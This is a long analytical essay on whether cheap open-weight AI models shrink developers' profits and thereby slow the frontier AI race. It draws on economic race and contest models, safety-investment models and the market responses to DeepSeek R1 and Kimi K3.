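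Most of these moats are still plans, so they are weak evidence that developers will keep their profits. They are better evidence that an open model alone isn't enough for a company to leave its supplier, because the company also needs to take its data, instructions and automated procedures with it. Narayanan and Kapur therefore want governments to consider rules on compatibility and portability before customers become locked in.

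If developers fail to move into selling products built on their models, other companies may take the profit. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, describe the main competitors as alliances of cloud companies and model developers, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, alongside Google, which does both. They think these alliances compete mainly to get their combined systems built into companies' operations, and less to have the technically best model. In that case, Amazon could profit from a customer's dependence on its cloud even if the model earned nothing.

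### Whether scarce chips protect profits

Nishball and colleagues don't expect competition to remove the developers' profits. They give two reasons.

Open models remain noticeably worse for real office work, whatever the benchmarks show. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $0.95 per million tokens of input and $4 per million of output, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus, yet it appears to have had very little effect on the price of Opus. Anthropic had cut that price by two-thirds in November 2025, but its margin probably rose anyway because its costs fell further. For example, if a unit sells for $15 and costs $9 to produce, the margin is 40%. If the price drops to $5 and the cost to $1.50, the margin is 70%. The margin can therefore rise while the price falls, although the developer has to sell more units to earn the same total profit.

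Their other reason is the shortage of computing power. Bertrand's theory assumes a company that undercuts its rivals can serve all their customers. If 100 customers want a frontier model and two developers have enough chips to serve 40 each, neither gains by cutting its price, because each can already sell everything it produces. Nishball and colleagues expect demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future, so developers will be able to base their prices on what their models are worth to customers.

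The shortage affects open models too. Their weights are free, but running them takes chips, and Nishball and colleagues report that the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip rose 40% from its low in October 2025. They also report that margins were widening at Fireworks and similar companies. Bertrand's theory predicts that margins will fall when companies run the same open model, because their products are nearly identical. The widening margins are some of the best evidence that the theory doesn't describe the market yet.

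But the evidence comes from enthusiastic customers. SemiAnalysis was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year, and its token spending equalled about 30% of what it paid its staff. Few companies get that much out of AI. Narayanan and Kapur reply that more data centres and more efficient methods will end the shortage. This disagreement can be tested. If chips become plentiful and margins stay high, the closed models must have some advantage besides the shortage.

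Garicano and Saa-Requejo look at the same shortage and expect most of the money to go to model developers' suppliers and to companies that reorganize their work around AI. They say developers have customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who face little competition, such as TSMC, Nvidia and the three main makers of memory chips. Silicon Continent allows an exception for work in which a developer's models improve through use, as Google's search engine did. Coding may be such a case, but many customers keep their data on their own servers and forbid developers to train on it.

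### Two markets instead of one

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, expects both sides to be partly right. In June 2026 he argued on his blog, Interconnects, that coding agents had created the first large group of customers who would keep paying a substantial premium for the best AI. He said he would pay $2,000 a month for his own tools. Small improvements matter to people who use an agent all day, and a closed developer can design the model, the software around it and the computing system to work together.

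Lambert expects open models to serve a larger but less profitable market. Many companies would choose an open model that was good enough for a particular task, then keep it for years because replacing it would take work. Different firms would host and customize the models, and competition at each step would keep prices low. He thinks this market will eventually be worth much more than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but with the value spread across many firms.

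In this future, open models remove most of the profit on routine work but leave the premium for frontier models largely intact. That would be a serious problem for the premise that cheap open models calm the race, because developers are racing for the frontier. Lambert's customers are mainly programmers, though, and it isn't clear how many other workers would notice the difference between the best model and one released six months earlier.

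Lambert also predicts that closed developers will delay selling their best models through APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use a model. The delay would save scarce computing power for their own products and make it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs. Open models might then fall further behind. Narayanan and Kapur call this prediction sharper than their own. Such a delay would be a large change for Anthropic, whose revenue in early 2026 still came mostly from its API.

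### How much innovators usually keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, studied American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001 and estimated that companies captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of the new technology they created (NBER, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, 2004). Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion when he extended the work to major industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005).

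In his estimate, innovators initially capture 7% of the benefit, and their extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the invention. A simple formula shows how this leads to such a small total. Suppose society's benefit stays constant each year, the innovator's initial share is *a*, its profits decay at a rate *d*, and people discount future money at a rate *r*. The innovator's share of the total value is then

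*a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*).

With *a* at 7%, *d* at 20% and *r* at 9% (a discount rate chosen to match his result), the result is 2.2%. If an AI developer initially captures half of the benefit but competition halves its profits every four months, *d* is about 2.1, or 210% a year. The developer's share of the total is then also only about 2%, so fast imitation can cancel out much of its initial pricing power.

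Investors have overestimated before how much companies would profit from their innovations. The value of American computer, software and telecom companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. NBER reports that in one of Nordhaus's examples, such a rise made sense only if these companies could keep 90% of the benefits of their innovations. His estimates for the whole economy would have justified a rise of about $400 billion.

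But his figure is an average, and he found that the share varied greatly between industries. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part of the benefit, while weather forecasters keep almost none. His data also end before Google and Facebook became giant businesses. Even at 2.2%, innovators would get $2.2 trillion on top of an ordinary return on their investment if AI eventually brought benefits worth $100 trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity therefore supports the view that developers will keep a small share of the benefits, but that share could still be worth a huge amount.

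An essay in Forward Future applies similar reasoning to open models. When inventors can't protect an invention, the profit goes to whoever controls something scarce that people need to use it, such as chips or data centres. Open models would then change who invests in AI and what they build, but wouldn't end the investment.

### Why companies give models away

Companies decide whether to release open models, and many do so to make money or to catch up with rivals. The argument that open models calm the AI race by reducing profits gives little weight to these choices.

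The simplest reason to release a model's weights is to sell a complementary product, which people use together with the model. Suppose a customer will pay $100 a month for an AI assistant, which needs both a model and computing power. If the model costs $60, a cloud company can charge at most $40 for the computing power. If the model is free, the company can charge up to $100, unless competition from other cloud companies lowers the price. Alibaba publishes Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) describes an economic model by Leisten in which releasing weights is profitable when hosting or business partnerships earn enough.

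Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, estimated how much companies gain from openness. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model on six aspects of openness, including its licence and what its maker revealed about the training data, and counted how many developers built on it each month. They found that short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate cost of openness.

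They attribute the rest to future gains. When outsiders adapt a model, its maker can learn from their methods and from the faults they find, then build a better successor. Having 100 more outside developers was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only Qwen had a statistically clear short-term benefit from openness. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

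Jamison and Yu couldn't observe the cost of openness, so they inferred it by assuming that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness. They could therefore mistake other motives for expected profit, such as a company's wish to please its government or attract researchers. The link between outside developers and later quality is only weakly statistically significant and is based on 62 pairs of successive models.

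Developers can also use cheap or open access to lock customers in. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, built a mathematical model with two periods. In the first, a developer decides how much to charge and how much technical information and access to share. Another company then adapts the AI model for its own product and learns how to work with it. In the second, a rival model arrives, and the company decides whether to switch. Openness makes the original model easier to adapt, but some of the shared knowledge also makes the rival easier to adopt.

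The developer's best strategy depends on how much the customer's experience with the original model reduces the cost of continuing with it:

- If experience matters little, the developer shares everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. Xu and colleagues call this Harvest.
- If experience matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, so that switching is harder. This is Defend.
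- If experience matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and shares more, though not everything. The customer then builds up so much experience that it stays. This is Dominate.

A low price can therefore be an investment in future profit. In Xu and colleagues' theoretical model, forcing the developer to share everything can backfire, because the developer may no longer expect to keep the customer and may raise its fee while it can. They call this the openness trap, and find that it can disappear if customers can transfer their experience to another AI model. Their analysis assumes the developer can collect a fee even when it shares everything. In practice, once a company publishes weights under a permissive licence, other companies can run the model and undercut the company's price.

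Companies can also release open models as a way of racing. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) links openness to the intense competition for global leadership in AI. Jamison and Yu interpret their results as a sign that companies accept losses now because they expect large rewards for leading later. If so, good open models exist partly because companies expect the very rewards that these models are supposed to remove.

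That also makes the supply of open models least reliable where they would reduce profits most. A company that is far behind gives up little by publishing its model, because few people would pay for it. As its models approach the frontier, it could sell them instead. Jamison and Yu found that the effect of openness on adoption falls as quality rises and becomes negative at a score of about 0.43. The best model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that the strongest models are too expensive for many users to run themselves. They also cite Habibi's finding that the incentive to release open models may fall as those models approach the frontier. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed after years of publishing its models fits this pattern, though a single decision can't confirm it.

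## Whether a smaller prize slows developers

Even if open models remove much of the profit in AI, the argument that this calms the race still depends on developers slowing down in response. They could spend less on research or release new models later. They could also take more precautions, such as testing models for longer.

Economic models of racing differ on how developers would respond to a smaller prize, largely because they are built on different assumptions about what a developer gives up by racing.

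### A contest for a smaller prize

The claim that a smaller prize slows developers is easiest to defend with a Tullock contest, a model in which rivals spend money to win a prize. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending.

Suppose the prize is worth *V*, one developer spends *x* and its rivals together spend *Y*. The developer's expected profit is *V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. It keeps spending until an extra dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² equals 1. With *n* equal developers, *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² and together they spend

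*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

Four developers competing for a prize of 100 therefore spend 75 in total. Each pays 18.75 for a one-in-four chance of winning 100, which leaves an average profit of 6.25.

Total spending is proportional to the prize, but open models reduce only the commercial part of the prize and leave the strategic part unchanged. Suppose they remove 80% of the commercial part. If that part was 60 of the original 100, the whole prize falls to 52 and spending falls from 75 to 39, a cut of almost half. If it was only 20, the prize falls to 84 and spending falls to 63, a cut of about a sixth. A private company would count the strategic part only if it expected a government to pay for it, or if it wanted power for its own sake.

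These figures are for four developers, but a smaller prize could drive some of them out. Suppose entering the contest costs 5. Each developer's average profit before that cost is *V*/*n*², so a prize of 100 supports four developers, since a fifth would reduce everyone's profit to 4. A prize of 52 supports only three, and their combined spending falls to about 35.

Open models also lower the cost of entry, because a newcomer can start from a free model. If that cost fell to 0.8, a prize of 52 would support eight developers, who would spend 45.5 in total. The new entrants would offset part of the fall in spending caused by the smaller prize, but total spending could not exceed 52 however many entered. With a prize of 84, the same entry cost would support ten developers, who would spend 75.6, slightly more than the original four spent competing for the full prize.

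In this contest, the losers get nothing. More generally, *V* is the difference between what a developer gets if it wins and what it gets if it loses. A free model lowers the winner's income, but it can also lower the loser's, so the difference may not shrink.

### Upgrading a model that already sells

In the LessWrong post that comes closest to defending the slowdown premise, a single closed developer charges the difference in value between its own model and the best free one. A free model that stays behind therefore doesn't change how much the developer gains from upgrading.

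The result changes if the developer expects the free model to overtake its current one. Let *f*(*y*) be what a customer would pay per day for the current closed model and *f*(*z*) what they would pay per day for the upgrade. For the first *k* days of a period of *m* days, the best free model is worth *f*(*x*), which is less than *f*(*y*). After that, a new free model is worth *f*(*x*′), which is between *f*(*y*) and *f*(*z*).

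Without the upgrade, the developer earns *k*[*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)] per customer and then nothing. With it, the developer earns *k*[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)] and then (*m* − *k*)[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′)]. The gain from upgrading is therefore

*k*[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)] + (*m* − *k*)[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′)].

If the open model had stayed behind the old closed model, the gain would have been *m*[*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)], which is larger by (*m* − *k*)[*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*y*)]. So a better open model either lowers the gain from upgrading or leaves it unchanged, and it lowers the gain most when it arrives early and is far ahead of the old closed model.

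For example, suppose the current model is worth $10 a day, the upgrade $16 and the free model $4. Over 300 days, upgrading adds $1,800 per customer. If a free model worth $14 a day arrives after 100 days, upgrading adds $600 before that and $400 afterwards, or $1,000 in total. An upgrade that cost $1,500 per customer would no longer be worth building.

The post makes several strong assumptions:

- All customers value AI equally and pay the full difference in quality.
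- Running a model costs nothing, and future income is worth as much as present income.
- Open models don't make closed ones cheaper to train.
- The developer wants only profit, and has no closed rival.

The last assumption matters most. According to the post, price wars between equally capable closed models would further weaken the incentive to train them. The prospect of a price war is a good reason not to build a model that only matches a rival's, but it can also lead a developer to build a better one.

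### Upgrading to escape competition

The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues described this possibility in 2005 as the "escape competition" effect. Firms that are level with each other may innovate more when competition gets tougher, because the competition takes away the profit they were making without innovating.

Suppose two developers sell models worth 10 to each customer, and running the models costs nothing. One developer can build an upgraded model worth 16, and its rival will not match it. If the best free model is worth 4, customers will pay 6 for either closed model. The developers keep their prices at 6 and split the customers evenly, so each earns an average of 3 per customer in the market. If one upgrades, the other can cut its price to zero, so the upgraded model sells for 6, the difference between 16 and 10.

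| Value of the free model | Each developer's income now | Income after upgrading alone | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the upgrade costs 4, it is profitable only when the free model is worth between 6 and 12. When the free model is worth less than that, developers already make a comfortable profit, which they would give up by upgrading. When it is worth more, it takes away most of what the upgrade could earn.

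This weakens the slowdown premise, because open models still trail the best closed ones. In the example, improving the free model up to 10 makes upgrading more attractive, and only improving it beyond 10 makes upgrading less attractive. Open models might therefore have to get much better before they slow developers down.

But the escape effect disappears if the two developers are already in a price war. They then earn nothing even when the free model is worth 4, so upgrading already gains 6, and a better free model can only reduce that gain. Anthropic's high estimated gross margin suggests that closed developers haven't been in a price war, which makes the escape effect more plausible.

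The assumption that the rival won't follow is harder to defend, given the upgrade treadmill that Narayanan and Kapur describe. Suppose upgrading costs either developer 4. When the free model is worth 4 and both developers upgrade, they share a margin of 12, and each keeps 2 after paying for the upgrade. If neither upgrades, each earns 3. But a developer that doesn't upgrade while its rival does earns nothing. Both would earn more if neither upgraded, but each will upgrade if it expects the other to.

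When the free model is worth 10, two upgraded models would earn 3 each, which is less than the upgrade cost of 4, so only one developer upgrades. When the free model is worth 14, neither does. So if both developers were already upgrading out of fear of each other, a better free model would reduce the number of upgrades from two to one, then to none. It would speed up the race only if they had managed to avoid upgrading before it arrived.

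### When the cost of racing is danger

In these examples, racing costs developers money. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models a race in which development is free but dangerous. Two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Advancing the frontier can cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

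If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the percentage gain in profit from further development has fallen to the percentage risk of disaster. For example, if another month of development would permanently raise a firm's profit by 3%, the firm continues if that month carries a 2% risk of disaster and stops if it carries a 4% risk. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, they may never stop, which would make disaster certain.

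The size of the profit doesn't appear in this rule, which is a problem for the premise that a smaller prize slows developers. If open models took away 80% of a firm's profit at every level of capability, an advance that would have raised profit by 3% would still raise it by 3%. The firm would have less to win by continuing but also less to lose in a disaster, so it would go exactly as far as before.

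If open models instead took a fixed amount from the firm's profit, the firm would accept more risk. Suppose it earns 10 and another month of development would add 0.3, a gain of 3%. If a free model cuts its profit to 2 and the month still adds 0.3, the gain is 15%, so the firm accepts five times the risk. This happens when customers pay only for the difference between a closed model and a free one. Open models make the firm more cautious only if they cut the gain from the next step by a larger percentage than they cut its existing profit, for example by copying each advance almost at once.

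The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't run out of money, so the model leaves out the most obvious way lost profits could slow a real developer. It fits a company with rich investors better than one that has to fund its next AI system from sales.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to "pace the frontier" to give safety research time to catch up. They ask when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government forcing them to.

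In the model, a safety threshold rises at a speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. It stands for progress in safety research and institutions, which the firms don't control. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Let λ be the rate of disaster during that time, which is constant in the simplest version. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. There are three possible outcomes:

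- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and firms that start level with the threshold can't keep pace with it permanently.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.
- Between these values, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

Suppose that α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is a half. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so both outcomes are possible when λ is 0.9. If open models halved α and β, because being ahead no longer earned much, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing would no longer be stable. But if open models raised α to 3, because a developer could earn a decent profit only by being well ahead of the free model, the lower cutoff would rise to 1 and pacing would collapse. The outcome depends on how steeply profit rises with capability, so multiplying every profit by ten would not affect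 it.

Pacing also depends on firms seeing what their rivals have built. When firms could end up either racing or pacing, a long delay between building a model and deploying it can rule out pacing, because a firm can gain a large lead before its rival reacts. If developers responded to open competition by hiding their best systems for longer, they would have more reason to race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* treats disaster as bad mainly because it ends future profits. A government that fears conquest may weigh disaster differently. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first state to build AGI gains decisive dominance over its rival. A disaster would hurt both states whichever one caused it, so the risk doesn't affect their decisions, and each state races for fear of coming second. Eliminating commercial profit from AI would not affect such a race.

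### How far research could fall

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the slowdown premise much more support. Gan models three companies competing during a takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

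A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ (the contest's sensitivity) is how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at a half, which gives a threshold of about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the companies, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction in danger of only 0.25%. A company deciding alone needs a larger reduction because it ignores the danger it imposes on the others and wants to take the prize from them.

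Gan then reduces π from a half to a quarter. If the rest of each company's value stays the same, this cuts the prize by two-thirds. The share of computing power used for research falls from 50% to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

By Gan's formula, a fall of over 80% in research effort makes the takeoff only about 60% longer, about 29 months instead of 18. This is because quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress, and because a company that goes slowly has more computing power by the time it reaches the later stages.

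These numbers depend heavily on the scenario. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project, then chooses the value of κ that makes racing companies devote half their computing power to research. Gan therefore assumes that the prize drives the race, so the model can't be evidence that it does. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed to 25%, the prize explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule. If that risk is below about 12%, no value of κ would make the companies race at the assumed speed.

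The model also leaves out what companies earn from customers during the takeoff. Open models threaten this income most directly, and a company that lost it might be unable to pay for the research it wanted to do.

### What new competitors would do

Open models might also bring more companies into the race, which in Gan's formula can cancel the effect of a smaller prize. Suppose the prize falls by two-thirds, to a tenth of the industry's value, while the number of companies rises from three to nine. Each company then has eight rivals to take the prize from and bears only a ninth of the danger. The threshold returns to about 8.3%, so every company goes back to putting half its computing power into research.

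That calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among more companies. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, each of the nine companies would have less reason to race and would put only about 3% of its computing power into research. But together they would bring the probability of catastrophe to roughly 70%, almost as high as it was before the prize shrank.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of those resources go into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

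If there are enough firms, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm staying out would suffer from another firm's disaster anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is a problem for the premise that a smaller prize slows developers, because such a firm keeps racing even after the expected value of success has fallen below zero.

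Cheap open models could also reduce firms' revenue, leaving them with fewer resources. In this model, poorer firms always take longer to build AGI. Having fewer resources also makes AGI safer when many firms compete, but more dangerous when only a few do, because those few cut back on safety as well as speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues fix the resources in advance, so the firms in their model can't respond to a smaller prize by investing less overall. The Tullock contest allows that response but doesn't include safety.

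### Open releases as moves in the race

In the models so far, open releases are mostly something that happens to closed developers. Gan also considers a case in which every company immediately publishes all its findings about AI capabilities. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also move a single shared frontier, so each would take the whole danger into account. The takeoff would last 69 months and the risk of catastrophe would fall to about 6%, the same as under a common rule.

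This result does not apply to today's open-weight models. They arrive months after the closed models they match, and their makers keep much of their research private. The delay brings back part of the contest, as Gan acknowledges, and published findings also help foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out. Complete openness might calm the race, but it would require companies to publish more than their weights.

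Companies may also publish models to improve their own position. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, assume that each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best rival, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. Publishing a model brings the developer improvements from outsiders, but it also helps its rivals. Under that assumption, a developer publishes if it gains more than its best rival does.

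Suppose three developers have made progress worth 10, 9 and 4, and publishing adds 1 to whoever does it. If the leader publishes and the second developer gains 2, both end up at 11 and the leader loses its lead. If the last developer publishes and the leader gains only 0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 5.5. The last developer therefore has a reason to publish, while the leader doesn't.

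Mladenovic and colleagues don't model spending, precautions or disasters, so their model doesn't show whether a smaller prize would slow developers down. But every release in it moves at least one developer forward and holds nobody back. Open models can therefore speed up progress directly, even as they reduce what developers are willing to spend.

### Precautions in a close race

A developer's precautions depend not only on the size of the prize but also on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) studies two rivals who can each make their technology safer by giving up some performance in the race. In most cases, more decisive races lead to more corner-cutting, because skipping safety work improves a developer's odds more.

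Even when the prize is small, a lead can strongly affect who wins it. In Gan's main scenario, a company one year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning. If the contest were twice as sensitive to a lead, that chance would rise to about 75%, even though the prize would be no larger.

Open models could make a slight lead matter either less or more. If free models are good enough for most customers, a slightly better closed model wins little extra business, so its developer has less reason to rush it out. But if Lambert is right, open models will take the routine work and leave closed developers with the customers who always want the best AI. The remaining profit would be smaller, but a slight lead could decide who gets it.

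Open models also help weaker developers catch up, and public weights show everyone how close they are. Emery and colleagues found that this information can reduce danger when rivals learn they are far apart, because they then compete less. But rivals who learn they are close may cut corners to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, and public information is often safer overall in less decisive races. The danger grows when the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, because weaker developers cut more corners and each side relies on the other's safety work. Cheap models that let many weak developers build powerful systems could increase this danger.

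For states, the effect of catching up also depends on how hostile they are to each other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when two states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so helping it catch up increases the danger. But if the states are bitter enemies and the weaker one is fairly capable, it will risk using an unsafe technology because that is its only chance of winning, and catching up makes it more careful. An open model could therefore increase the danger between one pair of rivals and reduce it between another.

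Developers may also deploy a technology too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that this becomes more likely as competing technologies become more alike. Open models could make them more alike, since many companies can build on the same weights. But companies may instead wait too long, hoping to learn from someone else's mistakes.

Better precautions don't necessarily slow the race either. When Gan makes all the companies raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5% to 25%, they respond to the lower risk by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the maximum. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but under a common rule on research the same safety effort would reduce it to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't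 limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the pace of the race unchanged.

Competition can strengthen precautions against ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. Accidents cost the firms money, and both they and the developer can pay for extra safety training. In the model, the firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors.

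A developer may invest too little because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training costs it 10 and saves its customers 16. If it can recover only half of that saving through higher fees, it gets back 8, so it doesn't do the training. A minimum safety standard would help, but a strict one could reduce profits enough to drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes and can profit from avoiding them, but most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people. The developer in Tsoy's analysis also charges for access, while a company that gives its model away collects no fee. It would need another reason to pay for the extra training, such as its reputation, or would have to leave that training to the firms that download the model.

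## What developers did when open models caught up

The releases of two Chinese models are close to a test of whether a smaller prize slows developers down. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and each nearly matched the best closed models of its time. If a smaller prize does slow developers down, the makers of closed models should have cut spending on frontier research after each release, or at least spent less than they had planned. They should also have released new models less often and moved people and money into products built on their existing models.

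Neither lower prices nor more data centres would settle whether cheap open models calm the race. Open models would shrink the reward for leading by pushing prices down, so lower prices alone wouldn't show that developers had responded by racing less. Companies need data centres to serve customers as well as to train new models, so building more of them wouldn't show that the race had continued unchanged.

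### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that let anyone copy and reuse it. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, Taboga (2026), an economist at the Bank of Italy, reports that R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. The paper also reports that DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview.

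DeepSeek's training costs alarmed investors more than its prices did. The company's figure of about $6 million was incomplete, but Stanford's AI Index had estimated the cost of training GPT-4 at $79 million and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $170 million. If a frontier model needed so little computing power, AI companies might buy far fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, erasing nearly $600 billion of its value, according to International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets*.

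But demand for chips didn't fall. Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April rose from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026. Taboga explains this with Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper increases its total consumption. The comparison includes no sales from before R1's release, though, because the 2025 quarter ended three months after it. Nvidia's revenue also combines chips for training new models with chips for serving customers, so a developer could have cut its research and still bought more chips.

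Taboga also estimated that the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter each week rose from 0.53 trillion when R1 came out to 7.49 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in late July 2026. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64% of the traffic at the start and 62% after a year. Their share then dropped to 23% in six months, though the number of tokens they processed almost tripled. So R1 doesn't seem to have taken much of the market from closed models in its first year, at least among OpenRouter's customers. The big shift came later, when many more good open models were available.

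Some American companies published open models of their own. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, and Nvidia announced its Nemotron 3 models that December. Taboga compares this to Microsoft's decision to support Linux, a free rival to Windows, on its paid cloud service. Taboga also lists Google's Gemma models, but Google had begun publishing those before R1, so they weren't purely a response to it.

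Taboga doesn't track rivals' research budgets or release dates after R1. But releases seem to have sped up. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 51 days between releases in the era of agents, which began ten months after R1.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and Moonshot promised to publish the weights later that month, according to Mint's *What to know about the Chinese AI models rattling US stocks*. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

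K3 was much less of a bargain than R1. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the index's tests, twice as many as the median model. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker open model, cost only $712. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared.

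K3 is therefore a poor test of what cheap open models do, but a better one of how developers respond when an open model is nearly as good as theirs. Even with a model that good, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within days because it didn't have enough computing capacity.

OpenAI cut some prices two weeks after K3's release. According to CNA's *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend*, the company cut the price of its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, by 80% and its middle model, Terra, by 20%, but left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that a faster version of Sol became more expensive. Google had just launched cheaper small models, and Anthropic had replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the stronger Opus 5 at the same price.

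K3 can't have been the only reason for OpenAI's cuts. Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, reported the day before K3's release that OpenAI was considering a 75% cut for its flagship, to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. OpenAI attributed the cuts to greater efficiency. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode*, the company said that better software had lowered the cost of running its models by 20%, and that another change had increased token generation by more than 15%. If both savings applied in full, each token would cost about 0.8/1.15, or 70%, as much as before. That could explain a price cut of around 30%, but not 80%. The rest probably came from OpenAI's margin or from savings it didn't describe.

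Releases showed no sign of slowing. Anthropic released Opus 5 a few days after K3, and it overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI began rolling out its next flagship on 3 September, seven weeks after K3, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it the most intelligent model in the world. Developers need months to build such models, so K3 can't have caused either company to start work on them, but it may have affected when they came out. Taboga mentions speculation that American developers keep finished models in reserve to answer a rival's release, but says no public evidence confirms it.

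American companies also defended open models politically. In late July, a large group of them, including most of the country's AI developers, signed an open letter on the drawbacks of banning Chinese models. Meta had begun retreating from open weights in April, so K3 didn't cause that retreat.

### How investors reacted

Taboga measured the market reaction to each event by comparing closing prices at the start and end of a short window. The window for R1 ran from 24 to 27 January 2025, because investors reacted only after outside analyses had circulated. For K3, it ran from 15 to 17 July 2026.

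| | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
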